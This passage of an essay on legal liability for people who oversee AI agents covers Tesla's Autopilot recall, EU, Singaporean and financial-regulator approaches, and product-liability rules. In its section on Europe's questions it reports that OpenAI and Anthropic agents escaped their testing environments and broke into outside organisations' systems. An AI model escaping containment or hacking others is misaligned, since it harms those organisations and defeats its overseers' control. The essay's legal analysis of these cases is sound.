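NHTSA asked why so many drivers had stopped paying attention in 211 of these 467 crashes (45 per cent), although it could easily have held their inattention against them, as happened to Uber's safety driver. It found that Autopilot encouraged overconfidence and did too little to keep drivers engaged, as Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* reports. This led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", at least 13 of them fatal.

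Tesla's recall followed in December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. In its defect report, which the agency quotes, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The company released a software update that added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer or used it away from highways. According to Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. This last measure was meant for drivers like the one in *Benavides*.

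NHTSA soon doubted that Tesla's recall update had done enough to fix Autopilot. In April 2024 it opened a second inquiry, citing crashes in updated cars and its own early tests (Carrier Management, 2024). Tesla had also stated that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. In one test, NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and updated software in when warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

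By early May, NHTSA knew of at least 20 crashes in Teslas that had received the recall update. That count alone does not prove that the remedy failed, because it does not account for how far those cars had driven or how often they would have crashed without the update. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for comparative data, including crash reports and records of hands-on-wheel warnings, The Washington Times (2024) reports. By opening the inquiry, NHTSA showed serious doubt about the recall but did not find that it had failed.

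NHTSA's choice partly reflects its legal powers. The agency regulates vehicles and their manufacturers, while the states license drivers. A recall can make a manufacturer change its product, but a state can still prosecute and convict a driver who relied on the old version and crashed, even though the agency considers that version's controls inadequate.

NHTSA's reasoning applies well to AI agents. A regulator that followed it would treat the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers as a fault in the approval system, hold the company that designed the system responsible for fixing it, and then test whether the fix had worked. Testing the fix matters at least as much as assigning responsibility for it, because a provider could add a more prominent warning that people soon learn to ignore.

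### Europe's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026).

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. These rules bind the companies that provide the models and are separate from the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. Providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including from loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Later that month, the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI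 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. None of these questions was about which employee was supposed to be watching the model.

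News reports go further than the Commission has, so it helps to separate what is established from what is not:

| Claim | Basis, as of 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents from both companies broke into outside organisations | The companies' own disclosures |
| The Commission sent both companies questions about these incidents | Confirmed by the Commission |
| The companies' earlier, voluntary documents were insufficient | A Euronews report |
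| Formal investigations may open in December or slip to January | A Bloomberg report citing unnamed people |
| Either company broke the AI Act | No finding |

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. The legal article on such fines covers providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it to fine a researcher who had been monitoring the test.

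The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents.

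Looking to the developer was also unusually easy here because OpenAI and Anthropic had built the agents and were running them, with no hospital or other customer in between. If the hospital's agent ordered the wrong drug, the provider could blame the hospital's settings and the hospital could blame the nurse. The Commission's questions are a good model for examining the whole system, but the Commission has not yet had to apply them to that kind of dispute.

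### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's government has tried to assign responsibility before disputes arise. It launched a voluntary framework at Davos on 22 January 2026 for companies using AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as the first of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it and published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

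In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA asks companies to "make humans meaningfully accountable". Under the framework, both the organisation using an agent and the people overseeing it remain accountable for what the agent does. IMDA divides the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design and monitor the agents, and security teams protect them. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults.

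For example, the Singapore office of the accounting firm PwC uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is responsible for whether the tool is suitable and whether people oversee it properly. The technical team chooses the model, sets the limits and manages updates. Staff check the drafts for accuracy before relying on them. If an update made the drafts unreliable, this division of responsibility should make it harder to put all the blame on the employee who missed an invented figure.

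IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For complicated work, the person should be able to edit the agent's plan as well as accept or reject it. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should block the action by default. These measures would give an overseer much more control than a stop button.

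IMDA's advice on checking the overseers themselves is weaker. It suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very fast responses may mean that people are approving its actions without checking them. Both measures are easy to misread. If one order in a hundred is wrong and a nurse checks 120 in a shift, even a nurse who made no mistakes would reject nothing on about three shifts in ten, because no wrong order came up. Three-second approvals could mean that the nurse is careless or that the hospital allows only three seconds per order.

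IMDA presents these figures as a way to audit whether oversight works, which is sensible if the company responds by reducing the workload. An employer could also use them to discipline the slowest or most sceptical reviewers. IMDA suggests looking for "outlier" humans whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues', but on an overloaded team the outlier may be the only person reading the requests. The accountability section sets no minimum time for a decision and does not protect people who often refuse.

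Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI gives senior leaders powers that fit their responsibilities, but the position of ordinary overseers depends heavily on their employer. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so a company that followed its advice on accountability but ignored its advice on workload would face no penalty under the framework itself.

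### Financial regulators

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval or exceed what the user meant to authorise. It suggested that firms consider where to require a human check, how to record agents' actions and how to restrict them, but it did not create a new post of agent overseer.

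FINRA has given more thought than most regulators to people who lack the power to carry out their duties, though its 2022 guidance on this concerns chief compliance officers. These officers are not automatically liable when a firm fails to supervise its staff. FINRA will consider charging one only if the firm made that officer responsible for supervision and the officer did not carry it out reasonably. Too little staff, budget or training counts against a charge, as do competing duties or a poorly defined role. The same test would help someone a brokerage had told to supervise fifty AI trading agents alone.

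In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems to have taken reasonable steps. The Senior Managers regime leaves this unclear. An executive has the power to question a supplier, but may not know which answers are good enough when nobody can fully predict what the agent will do.

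In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents and make boards and senior management responsible for oversight. When assigning responsibility, it is better to start with them than with the employee who clicks "approve".

### Penalties against overseers

No regulator appears to have publicly penalised an individual for failing to oversee an AI agent. The closest cases involve people in other roles, such as Abarca, who managed a conventional computer system, and the Northwest pilots, who were flying an aircraft. A criminal court, not a regulator, convicted Uber's safety driver.

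There are good reasons not to read much into this. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, and when they do, employed overseers will not be subject to its fines. Singapore's framework is voluntary. Agents that can work alone for long periods are recent, and enforcement can take years. Abarca was fined five years after the failure at TSB. Licensing bodies, such as nursing boards, are probably the most likely to act against an individual overseer, because they can judge a nurse's conduct without having any power over the company that built the agent.

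## Do oversight duties shift responsibility away from designers?

The law generally treats oversight as an extra duty, so appointing an overseer does not cancel the designer's duties. For example, when a nursing board disciplines a nurse, the agent's provider still owes the patient the same duties as before. But an overseer gives the designer someone else to blame in court, in a contract or in the press. How well that works depends on the type of claim, the country and how predictable the overseer's mistake was.

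### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidance, on how people should oversee algorithms in government. He found that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. He argued that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use and by shifting accountability from the leaders who chose a system to the frontline staff who work with it.

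Green's main example of false reassurance is the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a software tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green thinks the court should have examined whether the tool was accurate and fair enough to use at all. If the tool was too unreliable to use without a judge's supervision, there was little evidence that supervision would make it acceptable.

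Green's example of shifting blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the investigators less responsible than the chief and the companies, who had chosen to use an unreliable tool in a largely Black city when such tools were known to be less accurate on Black faces.

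The investigators were probably careless, as Green partly accepts, and the city also faced consequences. In 2024 it paid the man $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. The case shows leaders and vendors blaming frontline staff, but they might have done so without an oversight policy. Green does not compare agencies with and without such policies, so his claim that the policies themselves shift accountability is plausible but largely untested.

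### What the human is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, and one nurse could have several of them at once:

| Role | What the nurse would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong orders, including those that are wrong only for a particular patient |
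| Resilience | Take over or stop the agent in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give the patient reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Make sure the patient is not left to a machine |
| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Show that the hospital has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the agent down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a nursing job in existence |
| Interface | Pass information between the patient and the agent |

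These roles require different powers. A nurse meant to correct errors must be able to change the order, and one meant to explain decisions needs to know how the agent reached them. A nurse meant only to absorb liability needs no power. A hospital could therefore say that its nurse corrects errors, give the nurse neither the time nor the information to do so, and still have someone to blame.

Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might legitimately be responsible for it. They are concerned about accountability roles for people who lack these, and they suspect that designers will be reluctant to admit when an overseer's role is to absorb liability.

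In two disasters, blame first fell on the operators. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering control by accident. The Navy charged him with homicide, but he eventually pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Boeing, by contrast, failed to keep the blame on the pilots after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. Investigators found a design flaw in the plane's automated flight controls and learned that Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about the controls. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge.

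One likely reason for the difference is who investigated. The Navy had bought the navigation system itself, while Boeing faced regulators, prosecutors and Congress.

### Why oversight might leave the designer's duties intact

Defenders of oversight can reply that requiring human oversight does not weaken other safeguards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design for oversight, in addition to their separate duties on risk management, data quality and accuracy. A provider must still meet those duties even if a hospital using its system has an attentive nurse overseeing it.

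A human check can also prevent a great deal of harm. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when nobody had reviewed them, compared with 44 per cent when somebody had. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Human review was an improvement, but a system whose accusations are still wrong 44 per cent of the time needs a better design.

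This reply is correct about the law, but Green's objection is mostly about how organisations behave. One way to tell whether an overseer adds to a safe design or replaces one is to ask whether the buyer or regulator would have accepted the system without the overseer. Suppose a hospital would normally reject an agent that gets one order in fifty wrong, but buys it because a nurse will check the orders. The nurse is then a substitute for a better design. If the hospital demands the same accuracy with or without the nurse, the nurse's checks are an extra safeguard.

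### Blaming the overseer for causing the harm

A patient who sues the provider has to show that a defect in the agent, or the provider's carelessness, caused the injury. The provider may argue that the nurse's mistake was the real cause. American lawyers use the term "superseding cause" for a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

This defence can succeed when the operator had enough time and control to avoid the harm. *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996) concerned an oil tanker that broke away from its mooring in a storm off Hawaii. The captain got it clear of the immediate danger but failed to keep track of its position, and it ran aground more than two hours after breaking loose. The US Supreme Court upheld a finding that the captain's extraordinary carelessness was the sole legal cause of the grounding, so Exxon, the ship's owner, could not make the mooring's manufacturer or operator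 pay for its loss, whether or not the mooring was defective.

The defence usually fails when the later mistake was what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure, drove into roadworks and badly injured a worker. New York's highest court held that the jury could still blame the contractor, because a car entering the site was exactly the danger a proper barrier would have reduced.

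The nurse who misses a three-second warning late in a shift is like the driver in *Derdiarian*. The provider should expect some nurses to miss it, so the mistake should not relieve the provider of liability. The provider would have a much better defence if a nurse understood the warning and approved the order intending to hurt the patient.

Research makes it harder for developers to call overseers' ordinary lapses unforeseeable. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *AI Agents & Liability* that existing technical and social research can help identify the harms a developer should foresee and the reasonable steps it could take against them. After Anthropic's test of how often people approve dangerous commands, the maker of a coding agent could hardly claim that a tired engineer approving one was unforeseeable.

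A designer may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that an AI system's autonomy can hide the human choices behind its actions, and that liability may then fall on the nearest person, whether or not that person had control. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is less worried. He compares the difficulty of tracing an agent's effects to that in medical malpractice cases, where courts often have to decide whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He thinks the law needs specific adjustments rather than a new system.

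Courts do not always look beyond the operator, even if Herbosch is right that they have the rules to do so. Crootof and colleagues cite research finding that American judges regularly attribute accidents involving robots to a human in the loop.

### Relying on instructions

A provider may also argue that its agent was not defective because the instructions told a nurse to check every order. A similar argument helped the autopilot maker in *Goldsmith*, whose manual had warned about the unguarded switch. The argument is strongest when the designer cannot reasonably remove a danger and the overseer can realistically follow the instruction. In most American states, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, but this does not excuse a bad design.

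Many American courts hold that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a warning label and tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. The tyre exploded, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available. By the same reasoning, a provider that could have made its agent hold dangerous orders should not escape liability by telling nurses to watch for them.

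European law is more explicit. The introductory recitals of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explain that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including foreseeable lapses of concentration by someone operating machinery. The recital does not mention AI agents, but it closely fits the case of a nurse checking two hundred orders an hour.

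### Comparative fault and contracts

A designer that cannot put all the blame on the overseer may still be able to shift some of it through comparative fault, as Tesla did with the driver in *Benavides*. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software as being in a no-win position, because people blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and for enforcing bias if they follow it. A defendant could use either choice to assign them some of the fault.

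How much the designer saves depends on who has to pay the overseer's share. In some places each party owes only its own percentage, so the designer pays less and the victim must try to collect the rest from the other parties. In others, under a rule called joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which must then try to recover some of it from the rest. Under vicarious liability, the hospital will often have to pay the nurse's share.

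Comparative fault reduces a designer's liability most when the overseer was careless in a way that better design would not have prevented. A foreseeable lapse can still count as the overseer's fault, but the jury should then also hold the designer responsible for failing to plan for it. Juries have no formula for dividing fault, and they may well assign a provider a lower percentage if its lawyers spend the trial on the nurse's training certificate than if they have to defend the three-second alert.

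Contracts can shift the cost of a failure without establishing who was at fault. A provider's standard terms might make the hospital responsible for human review, limit the provider's liability to a year's fees and require the hospital to cover claims by patients. *Humans Outside the Loop* criticises contractual limits on liability for distancing AI companies from the harm their products cause and making victims less likely to receive any compensation.

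Such terms are usually enforceable between two businesses, especially if both had lawyers and a real chance to negotiate. They generally don't bind a patient who never agreed to them. But if the patient sues the provider and the hospital has promised to cover such claims, the hospital pays, even if the nurse's mistake was predictable. A freelance overseer who signs the same promise could be ruined financially, whereas employees often have legal protections against their employer, like those in California and Germany.

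Outside court, a company can blame a user without proving that the mistake was unforeseeable or that a safer design was unavailable. Amazon could attribute the Kiro outage to "user error" by an engineer without showing either.

### Europe's Product Liability Directive

Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to a victim because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage alongside the defective product. The Directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, which is strictly liable.

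Suppose a patient suffers €500,000 of harm because the hospital's agent ordered the wrong drug and the nurse missed the warning. If a court finds the agent defective, the agent's provider owes the patient the full €500,000, even if the nurse was careless. Under a Florida-style division of fault, the provider might owe a third of that.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the rule applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. That is also the deadline for member states to write the Directive into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which contained much the same rule about third parties but left doubt about whether software was a product. An agent sold earlier could still come under the new rules if an update, or its own continued learning, substantially modified it after that date.

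The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The Directive makes this easier, for example by requiring courts to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a patient could argue that an agent nobody could effectively oversee breaks such a rule. If a court agreed, the oversight requirement would make it easier to hold the designer liable, which is the opposite of what Green fears.

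A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but only if the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. It also has defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. But according to the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

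The Directive leaves out many of the failures that AI agents are likely to cause:

- Only people can claim, so a company that loses money because of a faulty agent cannot.
- It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.
- It covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes.
- It covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless people use the data for professional purposes.
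- Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

The Directive covers a patient poisoned by a wrong order, but not a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier or a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejected. Jason Lemkin could not have used it to claim for his deleted business database. Where the Directive does not apply, national law or the contract decides how far the overseer's mistake reduces the provider's liability.

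Article 13 does not protect overseers who are the victims. If a warehouse worker supervises a robot carelessly and it injures them, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of their fault. The same applies if the careless person was someone the victim was responsible for. A court might therefore find a robot defective because its design did not allow for a foreseeable lapse, and still reduce the payment to the worker who had the lapse.

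Article 13 protects the patient well from arguments about the nurse's conduct, but it does not settle who finally bears the loss. After paying the patient, the provider may seek a contribution from the hospital, or even from the nurse, if national law allows it. The European Union expressly left those national rules alone, so the nurse is not fully protected from the provider. The Directive prevents a contract from limiting what the provider owes the patient, but the provider and the hospital can still agree which of them will bear the cost in the end.

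### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on proving fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered companies as well as people, and any type of loss that national law recognised, including discrimination.

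It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have helped claimants who could prove that a company was at fault but not how that fault had affected what the AI system did. Under certain conditions, the court would have presumed the connection unless the company disproved it.

The relevant faults included a provider's failure to design a high-risk system that people could effectively oversee, and a deployer's failure to monitor the system according to the instructions or suspend it when necessary. A rejected job applicant could therefore have used a failure of oversight against whichever company had caused it.

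The proposal was not meant to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person made the harmful decision. It might have helped a patient harmed by an agent that sent an order itself, but probably not a patient whose nurse had followed a chatbot's recommendation. It also would not have protected overseers from blame. Without it, claimants not covered by the Product Liability Directive depend on each country's ordinary rules for proving fault and causation.

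### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one defence without settling how to divide the blame. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow.

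The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used this defence successfully, and cited the Air Canada chatbot case as one failed attempt. The law does not make providers strictly liable for their agents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains that plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their claim and that defendants can present evidence against it.

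A defendant can still blame an overseer. The statute allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude such evidence, and amendments in September 2025 clarified that it would not. Although a provider cannot tell a jury that the agent alone harmed the patient, it can therefore argue that the nurse should have stopped the order.

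In California, that argument can save the provider money. A finding that the nurse or hospital was partly at fault generally reduces what the provider owes for pain and suffering, although it may still have to pay all of the patient's medical bills and lost earnings. AB 316 might make blaming the overseer slightly more attractive, because a jury that cannot blame the AI has to divide the fault among people and organisations. There is no evidence yet that the law has had this effect.

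The ban also applies to anyone who "used" the AI, which could include the nurse. The California Nurses Association supported the bill, presumably because it expected companies, not nurses, to make excuses. If a patient sued the nurse, the nurse could not simply argue that the agent had acted on its own. But the nurse could still argue that the agent had sent the order too quickly for anyone to stop it, since that concerns whether the nurse was careless and whether the nurse's conduct caused the harm. A court will have to distinguish forbidden arguments about autonomy from permitted ones about causation.

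### Who pays for a safer design?

Shifting liability onto an overseer can make a worthwhile safety improvement unprofitable. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a $60,000 design fix would cut that chance to 2 per cent. The expected loss (the chance of harm multiplied by its cost) would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. The fix would prevent $80,000 of expected harm for $60,000, so society would gain $20,000.

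A designer that must pay for the whole loss makes the $60,000 fix, because it reduces the loss by $80,000 and so saves the designer $20,000 overall. Now suppose courts assign the designer only 33 per cent of the loss, the share the jury gave Tesla in *Benavides*, and the overseer or hospital bears the rest. The fix then saves the designer 33 per cent of $80,000, or $26,400, which is less than the fix costs, so the designer leaves the agent as it is. The designer would need to bear more than 75 per cent of the loss for the fix to save it money.

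Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, a common legal test named after an American judge. It treats a party as negligent if that party skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. This designer is negligent by that test, but still saves money by skipping the fix because someone else pays two-thirds of the damages. Htin also cites the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

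The example depends on several assumptions:

- The designer knows the probabilities and cares only about its average cost.
- Every victim sues and recovers the full loss, and legal fees are zero.
- The designer's share is 33 per cent with or without the fix.
- The fix does not affect sales, reputation or insurance premiums.
- Neither the hospital nor the overseer can achieve the same improvement more cheaply.

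Relaxing some of these assumptions would change the result. Bad publicity or higher insurance premiums could make the fix worthwhile for the designer even at a 33 per cent share of the loss. If many victims never sued, even a designer legally responsible for the whole loss might skip the fix. If making the fix cleared the designer of fault altogether, the designer's saving would rise to $33,000, which is still too little to justify the fix.

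Punitive damages can restore the incentive. Suppose the designer had to pay them after any accident, but only if it had skipped the fix. They would need to exceed $336,000 to make the fix worthwhile, or about $1.34 million if juries awarded them in only one case in four. If punitive damages could not exceed the compensation a company owes, as Tesla argues in its appeal, this designer would pay at most $330,000 in punitive damages, and skipping the fix would still be $600 cheaper.

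Bargaining over the price could also help. If the hospital bears the other 67 per cent of the loss, the fix saves it $53,600. The designer needs $33,600 more from the hospital to make the fix worthwhile, so any price increase between those two figures leaves both better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily may reach an efficient result however the law first divides the loss. But the hospital has to know how risky the agent is and be able to check that the fix works. If the designer sells the same agent to fifty hospitals, each may wait for the others to pay for the fix.

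The overseer may have too little money to bargain with or pay damages. Suppose the overseer is a freelancer with $20,000, no employer shares the liability, and each party owes only its own share. After an accident, the victim collects $330,000 from the designer and $20,000 from the overseer, and bears the remaining $650,000. The overseer would gain at most $1,600 from the fix and could not persuade the designer to make it. Under joint and several liability, the designer would have to pay the $980,000 the overseer could not, so the fix would save the designer $78,400.

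| What the designer faces | What the fix saves or earns the designer | Does it make the $60,000 fix? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $80,000 | Yes |
| 33% of the loss | $26,400 | No |
| 33%, plus punitive damages of $330,000 if it skipped the fix | $59,400 | No |
| 33%, plus punitive damages of $1 million if it skipped the fix | $126,400 | Yes |
| 33%, but the hospital pays $40,000 more for the safer version | $66,400 | Yes |
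| Joint and several liability with an overseer who has $20,000 | $78,400 | Yes |

Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, the designer starts in the top row, but a successful claim against the hospital could move it back down. If national law let the designer recover 67 per cent of its payment, the fix would again save it only $26,400. The designer keeps its incentive to make the fix only if it expects to recover less than a quarter of what it pays. A rule that protects victims well may therefore do much less to improve design.

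Making the designer bear the whole loss also has a disadvantage, because it gives the hospital no financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose the designer leaves the agent unchanged and the hospital could cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent by spending $30,000 on a second nurse, which would prevent $50,000 of expected harm. A hospital that bears 67 per cent of the loss would expect to save $33,500 and would hire the nurse, but one that bears none of it would save nothing by doing so. Liability therefore has to give both companies a reason to act. The overseer can neither redesign the agent nor hire a colleague, so making the overseer pay would achieve neither.

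## How can someone stay answerable without making the overseer a scapegoat?

Punishing overseers for an agent's failures does little for safety, but an overseer who answers for nothing has less reason to stay attentive. A fairer arrangement would hold the nurse responsible for the nurse's own decisions, and the hospital and the provider responsible for the system. To this end, some laws and proposals protect the overseer's job or move liability to companies, while others would make employers prove that oversight works or encourage people to report mistakes. Each approach has real examples, though few involve AI agents.

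### Protecting the overseer's job

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, applies to companies such as Uber that organise people's work through an app. Under Article 10, a platform that uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them must have enough staff to oversee those decisions effectively. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". They also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment".

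Overrides can matter a great deal to workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. An overseer who overruled such decisions would often be right, but might look slow or soft to a manager worried about fraud. Article 10 gives that overseer legal grounds for defending the override to the manager.

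Overseers may find the protection hard to enforce. If a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people who do platform work and does not mention the staff who oversee the software. An overseer would at least benefit from another rule in the Directive, which lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence.

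Most overseers cannot use Article 10 yet, because EU governments first have to write it into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Lithuania's parliament approved its law on 1 December (ELTA, *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*), but the changes apply only from January (15min, *Nuo sausio*). Simet and Bacciarelli list Germany and Denmark among eight countries that had not published a draft.

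Until Germany passes its own law, an overseer at a private platform there generally cannot enforce the Directive against the employer. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing the whistleblower directive late, but such fines do not compensate anyone who lost a job in the meantime.

### When a protected overseer makes a mistake

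Article 10 protects overseers "where they exercise their functions". This clearly covers someone who overrides an automated decision and annoys a manager. It is less clear whether it covers someone who honestly approves a decision that turns out to be wrong. Approving decisions is part of the job, so the overseer could claim protection, but the employer could reply that the rule doesn't cover doing the job badly.

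EU data protection law has had a similar rule since 2018. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to monitor how they handle personal information. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation must give the officer the resources the job requires and may not tell the officer how to do it. It also may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

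Financier Worldwide's *New DPO guidelines adopted by EU body* explains that regulators' guidelines treat even threatening a data protection officer with a penalty for doing their job as a breach. The organisation, not the officer, is responsible for complying with the GDPR. This is almost the opposite of a moral crumple zone, since the officer has some independence and the company cannot hand over its responsibility.

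A data protection officer can still be dismissed for doing the job badly. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its officer during a reorganisation. German law allowed this only for just cause, and the Court of Justice accepted that countries may give officers more protection than the GDPR does. But as Mondaq quotes the judgment, national law must not prevent the dismissal of an officer "who does not fulfil those tasks in accordance with" the GDPR.

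That limit answers the objection that job protection would keep incompetent overseers in their posts, but it doesn't settle what should happen to a nurse who works carefully and misses one warning in fifty. For such cases, lawmakers could allow discipline only for serious or repeated carelessness, and require the employer to prove that the overseer had enough time and information to do better.

An employer can also disguise retaliation as a complaint about performance. In a 2024 report, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, suggested that officers should be able to collect evidence of interference with their independence. It also suggested setting out the officer's duties and working conditions in an "engagement letter". A similar letter could state how many orders the nurse will check in an hour and who may change the alerts. If the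 hospital later doubled the workload, the nurse would have proof of what had been agreed.

Neither Article 10 nor Article 38 restrains a patient's lawyer, a prosecutor or a nursing board. Job protection helps overseers who are willing to speak up, but it doesn't give them more time to read a warning.

### Moving responsibility to the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", immunity from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, such as when it speeds or runs a red light. Every authorised car must have a company that answers for how it drives.

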